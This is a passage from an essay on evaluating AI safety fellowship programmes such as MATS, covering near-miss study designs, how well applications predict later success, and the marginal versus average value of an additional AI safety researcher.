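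How much this matters depends on what the field is short of. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety in 2026. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. This shortage makes employers very selective, and AI automation is raising the standard that newcomers have to meet. An extra junior candidate may therefore add little, while someone who becomes able to supervise others could add a lot.

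But a programme can help an employer without supplying anyone new. If admission to MATS is a reliable sign of ability, employers spend less time sorting through applications. One could estimate the time saved by asking hiring managers how much longer it would have taken to find the same person without the programme.

### How well first impressions predict

The audit proposes estimating whether people would have entered the field anyway by comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, as economists have done for research grants. This works only if luck largely decides who gets in near the cutoff.

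The essay *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, which urges people not to give up after a rejection, includes an exercise by an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 people they had met before 2021, all of whom were junior at the time but already motivated by AI safety. The researcher guessed how promising each had seemed at that first meeting, on a ten-point scale, and then rated how promising each seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since.

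The average change was only 0.05 points, so first impressions were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the change was 1.37 points, which is large given that most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people now rated highest had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

From this we can work out roughly how closely the two sets of ratings agree. If both have the same standard deviation σ, and the correlation between them is ρ, then:

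standard deviation of the change = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

A standard deviation of 1.37 means a correlation of about 0.06 if σ is 1, but a moderate correlation of about 0.58 if σ is 1.5. Both values of σ are compatible with most ratings falling between 5 and 8.

The true agreement may be weaker still. The researcher reconstructed the first impressions years later and warns, in a comment quoted in the essay, that hindsight bias may have affected them. This is also only one person's judgement, and the later ratings measured promise rather than completed work.

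MATS has better records. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* finds that application data can explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows each. According to an overview of the same analysis (MATS, 2026), a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards.

These figures cover only people who were admitted. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. An application form may well separate strong applicants from very weak ones but be of little use for ranking the best 120.

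Applications were somewhat better at predicting who would publish. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* considers pairs of fellows, one who later published and one who did not. Its model, based on application features, gave the one who published the higher score in 72 to 78% of pairs, while guessing would be right in 50%. These figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the model on the fellows it had used to build it. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was a score for the applicant's publication record. People who had published before tended to publish again, and they might well have done so without the fellowship.

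This evidence suggests that luck plays a large part in deciding between applicants of similar standing, as a near-miss comparison requires.

### The proposed study and the replies to it

The audit's main measure would be whether a person works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision on their application. Publications would be the secondary measure. Both are usually public, so the audit would not need a survey. The programmes already have the scores, but would need consent or another legal basis to use them this way.

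Some programmes don't have a single cut-off. At MATS in 2026, a language model graded the applications and about 600 people reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. The cut-off at 600 is sharp but of no use here, because people just above it almost never received an offer. A better comparison is between the last person each mentor accepted and the first on that mentor's waiting list. MATS put about 63 people on waiting lists that year.

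Small numbers are a bigger obstacle. Suppose a share p of people find jobs in the field and we want to detect a difference of d between those who just got in and those who just missed. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed on each side is about:

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p)/d²

With p near one half, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 98 people on each side. LASR Labs, one of the 17 programmes, admits 12 to 16 people at a time. If each programme contributed ten people from each side of its admission line, there would be 170 in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 15 points. But the result would be an average across programmes, which could be positive even if one of them was useless. A small study that found no clear difference wouldn't show that the training had no effect.

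Rejected applicants can also go elsewhere. If people who just miss a place at MATS usually join a similar fellowship, comparing them with people who were admitted will show how much better MATS is than the alternative, which may be very little. That is the right comparison for a donor considering closing MATS and leaving the others open. But if all 17 programmes were equally good substitutes, their effect would be overdetermined, and each could appear to have no effect even though together they had one. A study should therefore record which rejected applicants joined another programme.

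A different objection, from a reply drawing on experience at ML4Good, is that a near-miss study looks only at people near the bottom of the admitted group, while the programme exists mainly for those at the top. In a group of fifteen, the best three participants may have more impact than the other twelve combined.

The evaluator answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. This is a good point, but whether the programme adds less through them depends on how likely they were to succeed anyway. Suppose the best fellow's career is worth 100 units and had a 90% chance of happening without the programme, while the last fellow's is worth 10 and had a 30% chance. The programme adds 10 units through the best fellow and 7 through the last. If the best fellow's chance was 95% instead, the programme adds only 5 units through that person, less than through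 the last fellow. Nobody has measured these chances. As with research grants, the result for applicants near the admission cutoff is enough for a funder to decide whether to pay for more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

The MATS staff member objected that the fellowship aims mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, not to reach only those who would never have entered it. This is a benefit, since having someone ten times as productive as the average researcher start six months sooner is worth as much as having an average researcher start five years sooner.

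A single check after eighteen months could miss this entirely. Suppose 60% of successful applicants have jobs in AI safety from the sixth month on, and 60% of the near misses have them from the twelfth. At eighteen months the two groups look identical. But if F(t) is the share of a group with jobs after t months, the average time gained per person is:

∫₀^18 [F_admitted(t) − F_near-miss(t)] dt = 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months

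So the study should record when people started work as well as whether they did. The evaluator agreed that start dates would suit the study well, since they are also public.

Other people wanted a stronger test, in which MATS would choose at random among its best applicants for one round. The staff member replied that powerful AI may be only a few years away, so every cohort matters. Mentors also volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows. A full lottery would probably drive away some of those mentors, who are harder to replace than fellows. It would also be hard on an outstanding applicant who lost.

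None of this applies to a study of past decisions, because it takes nobody's place away. A lottery limited to applicants near the cutoff would also do much less harm than one for the whole cohort. If reviewers can't tell those applicants apart, choosing among them at random does almost no harm. If reviewers can, the lottery will turn away some stronger applicants in favour of weaker ones, but simply comparing those narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected would then be biased too.

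A programme could also analyse the data privately and publish the results only if they were flattering. To prevent this, it should announce which outcomes it will measure, and by what method, before anyone sees the data. The person who looks up each applicant's career should also not know who got in.

Even a perfect study of this kind would not answer the question about employers. The evaluator suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate had not applied. Their answers would be guesses, but guesses made at the time of the decision by people who had seen the other candidates.

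### What one more career is worth

A 2022 estimate of the value of a whole career in AI safety assumed that researchers together had a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where their work might matter, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. A reader objected that this gives average impact, not marginal impact. With 500 people, the field would surely have much more than half the chance it would have with 1,000.

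Suppose the chance is 8% with 500 researchers and 10% with 1,000. Dividing 10% by 1,000 gives each person 0.01 percentage points. But the second 500 raised the chance by only 2 points, or 0.004 points each, so the average overstates what one of them added by a factor of 2.5.

The error grows with the field. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% with a single researcher, and each doubling of the number of researchers, N, removes 5% of whatever risk remains. Then:

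risk(N) = 10% × 0.95^(log₂ N)

| Researchers | Remaining risk | Average reduction per researcher | Reduction from one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.1% | 1,160 in a million | 365 in a million |
| 128 | 7.0% | 236 in a million | 40 in a million |
| 1,024 | 6.0% | 39 in a million | 4.3 in a million |

With 1,024 researchers, dividing the total good they do by their number overstates the value of adding one more researcher about ninefold. Early researchers did most of that good, and a newcomer deserves no credit for it.

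The person who made the 2022 estimate accepted the point and added a correction. But another reader doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. A brilliant researcher might achieve little alone and a great deal with the right organisation around them, so returns could increase before they diminish. If they are still increasing, the average is too low rather than too high.

The 2022 estimate also assumes that newcomers should expect to contribute as much as the mean researcher rather than the median one, because a few people do most of the valuable work and newcomers don't yet know whether they will be among them. Early promise is only weakly linked to later success, which gives this assumption some support. It is less convincing for someone who got the last place on a programme, since the reviewers had at least some evidence that others were stronger.

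In 2026 a first-year university student built a calculator to estimate how much good a career in AI safety does, allowing for diminishing returns. The student assumed that each doubling of research effort reduces risk by 5%, that a new researcher is 30% as productive as the average for the first two years, and that there is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. Under these assumptions, a short career in AI safety does as much good as giving $13.6 million to GiveWell's recommended charities.

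The answer depends mostly on the inputs. The student used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, attributing it to a group of forecasters whose actual estimate was 25%. Correcting that input alone would make the answer 33 times as large. The calculator also counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born, and counting only the 8 billion alive today would cut the answer to about $1.2 million. The student has since said that the numbers are unreliable and that the post only illustrates what follows from a set of sceptical assumptions. The work could also do harm, a possibility raised in the dispute over RLHF. If there is a 10% chance that it raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, the expected benefit falls by a fifth.

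The student guessed the 30% chance of not being replaced, and supported it with figures from MATS showing that applications were growing by 80% a year and the number of working researchers by only 25%. But those figures suggest that a junior applicant is more likely to be replaced, because more people are competing for each post. They would support the guess only if few of the extra applicants were good enough to hire.

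In the table, the 1,025th researcher reduces the risk by 4.3 in a million if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. If there is a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken it, and no benefit otherwise, the expected reduction is 1.3 in a million, one thirtieth of the average. If the chance is 10%, the expected reduction is 0.4 in a million.
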